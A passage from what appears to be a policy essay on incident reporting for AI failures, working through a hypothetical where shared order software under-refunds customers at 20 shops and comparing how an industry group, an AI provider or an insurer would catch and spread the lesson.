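Insurance can also encourage secrecy. The insurer pays if the customer loses a lawsuit, so both benefit from keeping a damaging report out of court. Under the blueprint, insurers would require a structured account of the failure before settling a major claim, but lawyers could resist this for the reasons they gave Schwarcz and colleagues. Even Trout and colleagues, who favour pooling, doubt that insurers could persuade developers to share embarrassing near misses, and expect that some disclosure will have to be compulsory.

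### The short refunds on all three routes

The blueprint lists "improper refunds" among the ordinary losses that AI insurance should cover. Suppose 20 shops use the same order software, and each shop refunds 400 customers $12 too little each. Each shop then owes $4,800, a combined $96,000. The table shows what happens to the error along each route.

| Step | Industry group | AI provider | Insurer |
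|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone notice? | Only if a shop's accountant compares the refunds with the accounts | The same, because its records list the refunds as successful | The same |
| Does the shop report it? | Probably not, because other shops would get most of the benefit | Perhaps not, because the shop's engineer has already patched the fault | Probably not, because the loss is too small to claim for |
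| Does the report fit? | Poorly, because there was no attacker | Poorly, because the fault is in another company's order software | Only if the policy covers AI errors |
| Do other shops hear? | Yes, if the group sends a warning | Only if the provider contacts the order-software company or warns its own customers | Only if the insurer passes on the lesson |

Many insurance policies have a deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays itself. If each shop's deductible is $10,000, one insurer could cover all 20 shops and never receive a claim for their $96,000 in total losses. The shops' customers could trigger a claim by suing together, since the legal costs might exceed the deductible, but they would first have to notice that they were each $12 short.

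The order-software company is in the best position to help, because it could repair the fault for all 20 shops. The retailer's engineer would have to report the fault to that company, rather than to the assistant's provider, after patching it. The order-software company would also have to tell the shops to check past refunds, because a repair wouldn't return the money already owed to customers.

The insurer could find the fault without waiting for a claim by offering a discount at renewal to any shop that compared a sample of AI refunds with its accounts. If three shops reported the same $12 shortfall, the insurer could warn the other 17 without naming them. A shop might still hide a bad result if it expected the insurer to raise its premium, so the insurer would have to give the discount even when the check found errors.
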